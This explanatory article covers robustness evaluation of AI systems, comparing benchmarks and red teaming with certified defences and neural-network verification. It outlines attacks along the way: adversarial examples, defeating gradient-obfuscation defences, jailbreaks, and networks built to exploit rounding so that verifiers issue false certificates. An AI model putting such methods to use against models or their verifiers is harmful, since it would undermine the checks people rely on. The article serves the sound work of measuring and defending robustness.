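# Formal guarantees in the robustness evaluation of AI systems, and how they compare with benchmark testing

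## Robustness and how it is tested

Robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change in specified ways. A camera system that reads road signs should still work in fog, and a chatbot that refuses to help forge a prescription should still refuse when the request is written in slang. Developers usually measure robustness by running a system on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test cases, and reporting a score for its performance on those cases. A smaller body of research produces formal guarantees, which are statements about untested cases, proved from listed assumptions. How far anyone can rely on either kind of evidence depends on details that the word "robust" doesn't specify.

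### What a robustness claim has to state

Calling an AI system robust means little without specifying which behaviour is acceptable and which changes the system must withstand. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, stress that evidence of robustness to one type of change does not establish robustness to every other type. For example, a classifier that tolerates noisy images may still fail on images taken in fog.

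For example, a classifier might read road signs from a car's camera, and someone may slightly alter its images. Its specification, the exact statement of what counts as acceptable behaviour, could be that it outputs the correct name of the sign. The judge, which many papers call an oracle, is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether an output meets the specification. In this example, the judge can be a few lines of code that compare the classifier's output with a label that a person assigned beforehand.

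The perturbation set is the set of changed inputs that the system should be robust to. For an image x, a common choice is every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount ε, or |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. This set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x. Researchers often scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and set ε near 0.031, about 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. Even for a thumbnail of 32 by 32 colour pixels, this allows up to 17 values for each of 3,072 numbers, or roughly 10^3,780 images, which is too many for any test to check one by one.

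When the changes come from an adversary, the claim also needs a threat model, which states the limits on what the adversary can change, know and try. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the system's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but evaluators assume it to test against the worst case.

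A robustness guarantee also depends on what it assumes an attacker can change. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers misled a classifier by putting black and white stickers on real road signs. The stickers change a few pixels by a lot, which puts the image well outside the ε-ball, so even a proven claim about small changes to every pixel does not cover this attack.

Now take a customer-service assistant, a chatbot built on a large language model. Its evaluators sent it 520 test prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and it gave none. The number is the size of AdvBench, a widely used public list of harmful requests, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through the same case. (What 520 clean answers establish about the next customer is a question for statistics.)

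The assistant's specification, "give no harmful answer", is harder to apply than the sign classifier's. A person or another language model has to judge the answers, and as Kaur points out, a stricter judge that flags borderline answers will find a higher rate of harm in the same system. The perturbation set is also harder to write down, because there is no obvious ε for a sentence. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, note that a prompt can vary in its wording, its length, the quality of its instructions and examples, and any hostile text inserted into it.

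Claims also differ in how many inputs they cover. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) separates local robustness, which concerns changes around one input, from global robustness, which concerns all inputs. For example, "No permitted alteration of this photograph changes the answer" is a local claim and does not cover other photographs.

### Natural change, adversaries and new populations

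A system can perform well under ordinary variation and still fail badly under attack, so evaluators have to separate several questions that people often group under "robustness."

Natural change is variation that arises without anyone trying to cause a failure, such as blur or rewording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rephrase questions from four benchmarks, discarded the versions whose meaning had changed, and tested 13 models on the rest with random sampling turned off. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five percentage points, but answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, with gains on some questions offsetting losses on others.

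A new hospital is a harder case because many things change at once. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten large networks that turn images of tissue into features for diagnosis. All ten strongly encoded which medical centre a slide came from, a trace left by staining procedures and other local differences. Biological features outweighed that trace in only one network, and only slightly. When classifiers built on these networks got a cancer type wrong, it was often because the slide resembled slides of other cancers from the same centre. Kömen and colleagues later tested 20 such networks and found none fully robust, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025).

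Natural changes such as snow or a different stain do not fit inside an ε-ball, because they alter many pixels by large amounts without changing the correct answer. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for modelling natural variation separately for this reason.

An adversary searches for the one change that works. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the contrast as one between average and worst case. Write f for the classifier, x for an image with correct label y, and c for a corruption such as fog. Robustness to corruptions is then an average over corruptions, weighted by how common they are:

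E over c of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Robustness to an adversary is, in its usual form, the probability that the classifier survives everything the adversary may do:

P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ of size at most b )

Here δ is the alteration and b is the adversary's budget. A classifier that correctly reads 99.9% of the permitted variants of a stop sign scores well on average, but it fails the worst-case measure on that sign because an attacker needs only one variant that it misreads.

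The average over a new population is the failure rate, the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution leads to an output the judge rejects, and it does not concern any particular alteration. For the assistant, the relevant distribution is the deployment distribution, the messages real customers will send. The evaluators drew their 520 prompts from a different one, the test distribution. Kaur measured such a gap by comparing the text of AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

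A system that rarely fails can still have poor robustness to an adversary. If one message in a million makes an AI assistant misbehave, most companies could accept that failure rate, but not after someone finds the message and posts it online, where others can copy it.

### Benchmarks and stress tests

A benchmark consists of fixed inputs, a judge and a rule for turning the judge's verdicts into a score. For example, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to test image classifiers. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow, fog and compression artefacts, each at five levels of severity. The judge compares the classifier's answer with the known label. For each corruption, the scoring rule adds up the classifier's error rates at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet,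 an older network, so that hard corruptions do not dominate the score. The final score is the average of the 15 ratios. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network performs on corruptions it has not seen before.

AdvBench works the same way for language models, with harmful requests as inputs and the share of harmful answers as the score. The format is widely used. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 283 language-model benchmarks, many of which use another model as judge. Fixed inputs make results repeatable and let developers compare systems, but fixed test questions also leak into training data and inflate the scores.

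In a stress test, by contrast, the evaluator searches for failures, using the system's behaviour as a guide. For image models, the standard tool is projected gradient descent. Starting from an image, the attack computes which direction of change in each pixel would most increase the classifier's error, and changes the image slightly in that direction. If the result is outside the perturbation set, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted point. It repeats these steps, often hundreds of times.

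If this attack leaves 600 of 1,000 road-sign images correctly classified, the classifier's accuracy under attack is 60%. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every permitted change, is at most 60% and could be far lower, since a better attack might cause it to misclassify more images.

For language models, the search is usually called red teaming, and people or programs can carry it out. At the DEF CON security conference in 2023, participants in a public challenge probed generative models for failures. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues automated the work by having language models write the test cases. The paper says that red teaming finds weaknesses but lacks standard scoring and repeatable comparison.

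Stress testing overlaps with benchmarking. A team that saves its successful attacks and reruns them on the next model has made a benchmark, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes how automation has blurred the distinction between the two. The same paper quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describing red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative evaluation. A stress test that finds a failure shows that the system fails on that input. If the test finds no failure, the system may be robust or the search may have been weak, and the result alone is not enough to tell which.

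### Adversarial examples and the demand for proofs

Researchers learned how much a weak search can hide from a decade of work on image classifiers. They had known since at least 2004 that spammers could craft messages to slip past simple filters. In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that the neural networks then transforming computer vision had a similar flaw. (Biggio and colleagues found an effective attack independently the same year.) For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest alteration r that makes the network answer l:

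minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel still in its valid range

Finding the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image is hard to do exactly, but Szegedy and colleagues used an approximate method that succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied. The changes were nearly invisible. In one well-known set of pictures, AlexNet labels altered images of ordinary objects "ostrich." The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples.

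In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, heavy random noise made the images hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial alterations about a sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero. Testing the classifier on random samples around an image would therefore have been badly misleading about its safety. Many adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, so an attacker could prepare them without access to the target.

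Researchers soon proposed defences. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a single-step method for producing adversarial examples, fast enough that they could be mixed into the training data. This approach is called adversarial training. Networks trained against the one-step attack were still vulnerable to stronger ones. Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation, another early defence, and also evaded ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples.

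Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained why so many defences had seemed to work. They studied nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, which an attack uses to work out which way to change each pixel. A defence might, for instance, pass each image through a clean-up step that has no usable gradient. The attack then stalls and the measured accuracy stays high, even though images that the model would misclassify still exist. Since the clean-up step barely changes the image, the attacker can run it as normal but compute the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. With this and related methods, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, under the threat models the defenders had chosen. A stronger, many-step form of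 adversarial training survived, but its accuracy under attack was only 47% on a standard set of small images.

They also attributed the pattern to an asymmetry between attackers, who have to exhibit only one successful attack, and defenders, who "must show no attack can succeed". Experiments cannot show that, because each one tests only the attacks its designers thought of. Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen more defences, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still finds no defence that combines scale, provable guarantees and practical robustness for systems that handle both images and text.

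Some researchers had already concluded that only proof would end the contest between attacks and defences. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) argues that security against adversarial examples needs something comparable to differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data whose guarantees hold against every hypothetical adversary. Athalye and colleagues left two defences out of their 2018 study because they came with proofs. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed one of them in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), which opens with the question "Can we somehow end this arms race?"

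Any particular attack gives a lower bound on the damage the best possible attack could do. Raghunathan and colleagues computed an upper bound for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and trained the network to keep that bound low. The network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test digits. They proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could push its error on the test set above 35%. An error rate of 35% would be poor for this task, but the guarantee covers every attack within that pixel limit, including those nobody had yet invented.

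## What a guarantee attached to an evaluation says

The 35% bound that Raghunathan and colleagues proved holds for one trained network, one set of test digits and one limit on how much each pixel may change. It does not cover a retrained copy of the network, or an attacker who changes pixels by more than that limit. Every guarantee has similar limits. A certificate applies to one particular system, and often to one particular input.

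### The parts of a guarantee

To state a guarantee in full, evaluators have to give six things: the exact system, the specification and its judge, the inputs covered, a quantifier, a confidence level and the assumptions. The quantifier fixes whether the claim is about every covered input or about all but a stated fraction of them. The confidence level is the probability, over repetitions of the whole evaluation, that the bound it reports is true. For the road-sign classifier and the customer-service assistant, the parts could look like this:

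| Part | Road-sign classifier | Customer-service assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | One trained network with fixed weights, running on the car's computer | One version of the model, with its standing instructions, filters and sampling settings |
| Specification and judge | Output the correct name of the sign; code compares the output with a person's label | Give no harmful answer; a named language model decides which answers are harmful |
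| Inputs covered | Images within ε = 8/255 of one photograph | Prompts from the source that supplied the 520 test prompts |
| Quantifier | Every such image | All but at most 1% of such prompts |
| Confidence level | Not needed, since the proof involves no sampling | 99% |
| Assumptions | The computer's arithmetic matches the proof; the proving software works correctly; the label is right | The 520 prompts are independent random draws from their source; the judge's verdicts are right |

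The assistant's 1% comes from a short calculation. If it gave harmful answers to 1% of such prompts, the probability of 520 harmless answers in a row would be 0.99^520, or about 0.5%. Evaluators who treat 520 harmless answers as proof of a rate below 1% will therefore wrongly draw that conclusion less than 1% of the time. Kaur calculates that 299 harmless answers would be enough at 95% confidence. The weak point is the assumption that prompts are drawn independently, since AdvBench is a fixed published list and not a random sample of requests.

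The harm rate depends on the model and the judge. According to Kaur, it also depends on the threat model, the sampling and how evaluators try to elicit harm.

Whether a guarantee covers all inputs or nearly all of them matters most when an attacker chooses the input. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) describes a relaxed standard called probabilistic robustness, which tolerates failures on up to a stated share κ of the inputs around an original. With κ at one in a million, about 10^3,774 of the roughly 10^3,780 permitted variants of a small colour image may fool the classifier. Random noise would almost never produce one, but an attack that follows the gradient might find one in seconds.

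### Claims that are easy to mix up

Suppose an evaluator reports an accuracy of 70%, plus or minus 2 points, with 95% confidence. This guarantees that the estimate is close to the true accuracy, but the estimate could be just as precise for a system with an accuracy of 20%. To get a guarantee about the system, someone has to set a requirement, such as an accuracy of at least 65%, and check that the whole interval lies above it.

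The meaning of an interval also depends on which quantity it estimates. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also include the uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the benchmark. Two language models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

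The confidence level concerns the risk of a false certificate, but people also misread it as the share of inputs that are safe. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certifies a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. The vote's exact probabilities can't be computed, so the method estimates them by sampling. The resulting certificate covers every alteration up to a given size, but there is a small chance that a misleading sample has made it false. The evaluator sets that chance in advance. At 99% confidence, an evaluator who certifies 1,000 images should expect up to ten false certificates on average. Certifying each image at 99.999% is a simple way to get 99% confidence that all 1,000 certificates are true.

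Some guarantees hold only on average over inputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces a certificate that needs many runs of the network with a check that needs one. In the paper's test on ImageNet photographs, the certificate took 1,950 runs per image, and each certified image got its own guarantee. The check guarantees that, on average over future images, at most 5% will pass it although an attack has changed their classification. These failures need not be spread evenly, so if stop signs made up 3% of the images, the check could wrongly approve an altered version of every stop sign and stay within its bound. The guarantee also assumes that the future images, before any attack, come from the same source as those used to set up the check.

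A similar problem arises when a robustness score averages over the parts of an answer. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines one score, R, as the share of inputs on which no permitted change alters the system's decision. Let V be the probability that an attack produces a harmful output, and β the share of unaltered inputs that already produce one. If every attack stays within the perturbation set, then

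V ≤ β + (1 − R)

The bound holds because, when an attacked input leads to a harmful output, either the original input did too, which has probability β, or the attack changed the decision. The attack can change the decision only on inputs that are not robust, and their share is 1 − R. The bound does not apply to most jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), because they change far more of the text than the perturbation set allows.

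For generated text, Maloyan defines another score. It compares the model's next-word probabilities under the original and altered prompts at each step of a fixed reference answer, then averages the differences. Maloyan knows of no bound on harm that follows from this average, and a hypothetical case shows why one is hard to get. Suppose the reference answer is a 200-word refusal that begins with "Sorry", and the altered prompt makes the model certain to begin with "Sure". The difference at the first word is 1, the maximum. Every later step compares the model's predictions after "Sorry", which can be identical under the two prompts. If they are, the average difference is 1/200 and the stability score for this prompt is 0.995, even though the model reliably gives a harmful answer to the altered prompt.

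### Sound, complete and vacuous methods

A method is sound if it never certifies a false statement, provided its assumptions hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returns "unknown" for every question is sound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) calls a certifier vacuous if it certifies no input.

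Most practical methods are sound and incomplete. Maleki and Adibi (2026) explain why in *Cascading Robustness Verification*. Let m be the largest lead that any wrong class can gain over the right one when the image changes within the perturbation set. The classifier is robust on that image if m is negative. Computing m exactly is usually too slow, so a verifier, a program that looks for a proof, computes a number M that is at least m. If M is negative, so is m, and the certificate is true. If m is −0.3 and M is +0.1, the classifier is robust on that image but gets no certificate.

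Definitions of completeness vary. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) ties it to the absence of false alarms. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a complete verifier as one that certifies every input on which the network is robust. By this definition, an attack program that reports "robust" whenever it finds no failure is complete, because a robust input has no failure to find. It is also unsound, since a weak attack misses failures that exist.

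The assumptions behind a guarantee can fail in practice. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that earlier certification programs could issue false certificates that an attacker could exploit. They wrote a certifier and proved its code correct, but the proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, and computers round. Murray later searched for false certificates caused by rounding and found none on ordinary trained networks at the usual perturbation sizes. Murray then added huge constants inside a digit classifier that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors on a real computer. Test accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found a nearby image that the network classifies differently. Szász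 and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of a computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. The networks misled every verifier the team tested.

Rounding looks harmless in a network that nobody has tampered with, but serious in one from an untrusted supplier. A verifier that accounts for rounding can end up certifying very little. GPUPoly, for example, certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks in Murray's comparison.

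### Certified accuracy, robust accuracy and accuracy under attack

Robust accuracy is usually unknown, but evaluators can trap it between two numbers that they can compute. The upper one is accuracy under attack. The lower one is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which they have a proof of correctness under every permitted change. (For the digit classifier of Raghunathan and colleagues, it was 65%.)

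Take any test image that counts towards certified accuracy. If the method is sound, the classifier gets this image right under every permitted change, so the image also counts towards robust accuracy. And if the classifier gets an image right under every permitted change, no attack that stays within the perturbation set can make it fail, so the image counts towards accuracy under attack as well. Therefore

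certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The inequalities hold only if all three numbers refer to the same system, test images, judge and perturbation set. For example, a certified accuracy for tiny changes can easily exceed an accuracy under attack for larger ones. If the certificates hold only with some confidence, so does the left-hand inequality.

Suppose a verifier certifies 600 of 1,000 road-sign images, and the classifier still reads 720 correctly after the strongest available attacks. Certified accuracy is 60%, accuracy under attack is 72%, and robust accuracy is somewhere in between. The evaluators have a proof of robustness for 600 images, a demonstrated failure for 280, and neither for the remaining 120. Those 120 could be robust or vulnerable, because a better verifier might certify some of them and a stronger attack might make the classifier misread others.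 If a second classifier scored 50% and 80%, the evaluators could not tell which of the two was more robust.

In practice, the gap between certified accuracy and the upper bound on robust accuracy can be wider. Maleki and Adibi report a digit classifier whose robust accuracy could be at most 48%. A computationally intensive verifier certified only 22% of the test images, partly because it failed to finish on some of them. When they first ran a verifier that needed less computation and used the original one on the remaining images, certified accuracy rose to 36%, with no change to the network. Mu and Lim add that ranking models by accuracy under attack can put them in the wrong order, particularly if developers trained some of them against the attack used in the evaluation.

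These numbers describe a fixed set of test images. To say something about future images, evaluators need a further step, which *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) takes with Hoeffding's inequality, a limit on how far the average of independent draws can stray from its true value. If s of m independently drawn test images have certificates of correctness, then with confidence 1 − ψ the share of future images on which the classifier is robust is at least

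s/m − √( ln(2/ψ) / (2m) )

For 600 certificates among 1,000 images and 99% confidence, this comes to about 54.8%. The figure holds only if the future images come from the same source as the test images.

### Hard cases

A classifier that answers "stop sign" for every image gets a certificate of stability on every image, however large the perturbation set, because no alteration changes its answer. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) uses such a classifier to show that a certificate can be true but useless. Certified accuracy reveals the problem because it counts only images that have both a certificate and the right label. If 100 of 1,000 test images show stop signs, this classifier's certified accuracy is 10%, while the share of images with a certificate, which some papers also report, is 100%. In the ImageNet test of Zargarbashi and colleagues, the compute-intensive method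 certified 70% of images, but only 56% of all images had both a certificate and the right label.

A chatbot that refuses every request meets the specification "give no harmful answer" on every possible prompt. No stricter proof would reveal that it is useless. The developers would have to add to the specification that the chatbot must answer legitimate questions.

A certificate can also apply to a wrong answer. If the classifier reads a yield sign as a stop sign and no permitted change alters this, the certificate of stability is true, but the car still stops in the wrong place. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that proving a prediction correct would require the right label, which a system in use does not have.

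Cullen and colleagues add that an image can get a certificate after an attacker has altered it, which is part of their case that certificates do not yet provide security. But a successful attack can produce an image with a valid certificate only if the attacker changed the image by more than the certificate's radius. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph by at most ε, and the altered image gets a certificate of radius ε. The certificate then covers the original photograph too, so the classifier must give both the same answer and the attack has failed.

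Finally, a guarantee can be vacuous. "This system fails on at most 100% of inputs" fits the definition of a guarantee, but it is true of every system, at any confidence level and with no assumptions, so it excludes nothing. Evaluators can arrive at such a bound by accident. If 5 of 10 test images are certified robust, Hoeffding's inequality at 99% confidence gives a lower limit of 0.50 − 0.51 for the proportion of future images on which the classifier is robust. This is below zero, so the bound does not rule out a proportion of zero.

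## Proofs that cover every input in a set

Formal verification calculates with a whole set of inputs at once instead of testing them one by one. An evaluator specifies the set of inputs and a property the output must have. A verifier then proves the property for every input in the set, finds a counterexample (an input in the set for which the property fails), or stops without an answer. More than a dozen verifiers for neural networks exist, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025).

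### Bounding a network layer by layer

The basic method works on a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and each may move up or down by at most e. Two hidden units feed one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂ − 1

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The specification requires y to stay positive. In a classifier, y could be the right class's score minus a wrong class's score. With unaltered inputs, y is 1.

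Let e be 0.3. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. Here x₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and x₂ between −0.3 and 0.3, so x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ both lie between 0.4 and 1.6. ReLU doesn't change these ranges. The lower bound on y is therefore 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, which is too low to prove that y is positive for every input in the set.

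y can't get that low, because the first unit reaches 0.4 only if x₂ is 0.3, and the second only if x₂ is −0.3. The interval calculation treats the two units as if they could vary independently, although they share both inputs.

Linear bound propagation keeps the connection by bounding each unit with a formula in the inputs. Both sums are positive throughout the set, so ReLU passes them on unchanged and x₂ cancels out:

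y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1

The smallest permitted x₁ is 0.7, which gives a minimum of 0.4. This is the true minimum, and it proves the property. Interval bounds prove it only for e below 0.25, while linear bounds prove it for every e below 0.5. No method could prove it for e of 0.5 or above, because the inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0 are then permitted and give y = 0.

### Splitting the problem when bounds are too loose

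Linear bounds lose accuracy when a unit's sign is undecided. At e = 0.6, both sums range from −0.2 to 2.2, so each ReLU may or may not output 0. The original property is now false, since x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0 give y = −0.2. (Many verifiers run an attack first to catch such cases cheaply.)

Suppose the specification is instead that y stays below 2.25. Between −0.2 and 2.2 the graph of ReLU has a bend, and a verifier can replace it with the straight line above it that joins its two ends. If z is the sum that enters the unit, then

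ReLU(z) ≤ (11/12)(z + 0.2)

Adding the two units gives y ≤ (11/12)(2x₁ + 0.4) − 1. This bound is 2.3 at x₁ = 1.6, the largest permitted value. The true maximum is 2.2, so the property holds, but the bound is slightly too loose to prove it.

Branch and bound splits the problem by the sign of an undecided unit's input and bounds each case separately. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₁ is 0 and y is at most 2.2 − 1 = 1.2. Otherwise, h₁ equals x₁ − x₂ exactly, but the line for h₂ still allows y to reach 2.3, which is above 2.25. The verifier then splits this case again by the sign of x₁ + x₂. If that sum is negative, y is at most 1.2. Otherwise, y is 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 2.2. In all three cases y stays below 2.25, so the property is proved.

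Two undecided units allow four combinations of signs, but the verifier needed only three cases because it proved the first without splitting it further. On large networks, whether a proof finishes depends on such savings. Once a case fixes the sign of every unit, the network is linear within that case, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the network's exact minimum there. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic.

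### Why exact verification is hard

With k undecided units there can be 2^k cases. ACAS Xu is a much-studied set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 units, so if all 300 were undecided there could be about 2 × 10^90 cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*), so a better method is unlikely to remove this growth in general. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but finding one can be as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

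*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark called SAT ReLU that uses the connection directly. It starts from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. A network can subtract one such unit per condition from 1, so that its first output reaches 1 only if every condition holds.

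The inputs may take any value from 0 to 1, so the network needs a second output to rule out values other than 0 and 1. This output can be the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x, where each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The verifier then has to decide whether the first output can reach 1 while the second is 0. A verifier that answered every such question quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no method can do that.

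NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. Three of the seven tools in the 2025 competition solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems, which had up to 100 variables. On ACAS Xu, verification originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

### Lipschitz bounds

Bounding how fast the output can change also avoids the search. A Lipschitz bound is a number L such that changing every input by at most e changes the output by at most L × e. If the output starts at y₀, it stays positive for every e below y₀/L.

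In the small network, moving both inputs by e changes each hidden sum by at most 2e. ReLU never enlarges a change, and the output adds two units, so y changes by at most 4e. With L = 4 and y₀ = 1, the certificate covers every e below 0.25. The smallest correct L is 2, which would cover every e below 0.5, but the layer-by-layer calculation gives a larger L for the same reason that interval bounds are loose.

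The loss can grow quickly with depth. A simple global bound multiplies together the largest possible stretch of each layer, even if no input is stretched that much by every layer. If this overestimated the combined stretch of a ten-layer network by a factor of 1.5 per layer, L would be about 58 times too large and every certified radius about 58 times too small.

In return, the evaluator computes L once and can use it for every input. Certifying another image takes one run of the network and a division. Developers can also train a network to keep L small, though this limits which functions it can learn. Murray's false certificates came from a certifier of this kind, so rounding can still cause errors even when the calculation is simple.

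### What current verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2025 eight teams entered and one withdrew. The organisers ran the remaining seven tools on rented computers of equal cost, with standard file formats for networks and properties. Each benchmark's proposer chose the time limits for its problems, up to a total of six hours. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants, and the extended track had another nine.

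A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150 points, and a timeout or "unknown" scored 0. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100, which made 1,600 the highest possible total for the regular track.

The organisers also had to decide what counts as a valid counterexample. Some counterexamples broke the specification on a team's computer but not on the organisers', because the two computers rounded differently. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition both with no tolerance and with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table shows the 2025 scores without tolerance and the wrong answers under both rules. It also shows the regular-track results from July 2026, taken from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

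| Tool | 2025 score (of 1,600) | 2025 wrong answers, without / with tolerance | 2026 score (of 2,400) | 2026 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 0 / 0 | 2,344.0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 5 / 17 | 1,725.5 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 0 / 2 | 1,813.6 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 2 / 20 | 1,055.5 | 1 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 0 / 19 | 1,149.5 | 0 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 0 / 0 | 489.3 | 58 |
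| SobolBox | 593.3 | 55 / 437 | 450.8 | 2 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | – | 2,278.6 | 0 |

(Wrong answers include counterexamples that a tool claimed but did not supply.)

α,β-CROWN, which won both years, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Its team proposed at least seven of the 25 benchmarks in 2025, so its lead may partly reflect the choice of problems. SobolBox instead estimates the range of outputs using samples and an optimiser, and its developer calls its findings that a property holds "high-confidence but unsound".

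The largest network in 2025 was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems on it, with 17 proofs and one counterexample. Some of these problems allow only one pixel to change, which makes them much easier than one would expect from the parameter count. On two small vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, the same tool settled only 125 of 200 problems with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. These networks contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the benchmark excluded images that a simple method could certify or an attack could break. Even so, the number of parameters alone does not reliably predict whether a verifier will succeed. For networks too large for any of these methods, evaluators can use randomized smoothing.

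The 2025 extended track included three networks that read German road signs, two of them with over 95% accuracy on ordinary test images. Only α,β-CROWN scored on this benchmark. It found counterexamples to 43 of the 45 properties and proved none. The properties covered just three images per network, too few to estimate robust accuracy reliably, but they show that a network with high test accuracy can still have failures that are easy to find.

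In 2026 the competition grew to 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. Of the 3,373 regular problems, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164, or about 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and no wrong answers. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple gives an idea of what the more elaborate methods add. It runs an attack and then tries linear bounds, without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Part of the gap in proofs arises because some benchmarks exclude problems that basic linear bounds can solve.

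Competition problems have to fit a time budget, so they make verifying a whole test set look faster than it is. Ladner and colleagues also report a larger experiment on six image classifiers trained specifically to be certifiable. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image to verify each network on 10,000 test images. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, and those timeouts alone would take about 35 days on a single machine.

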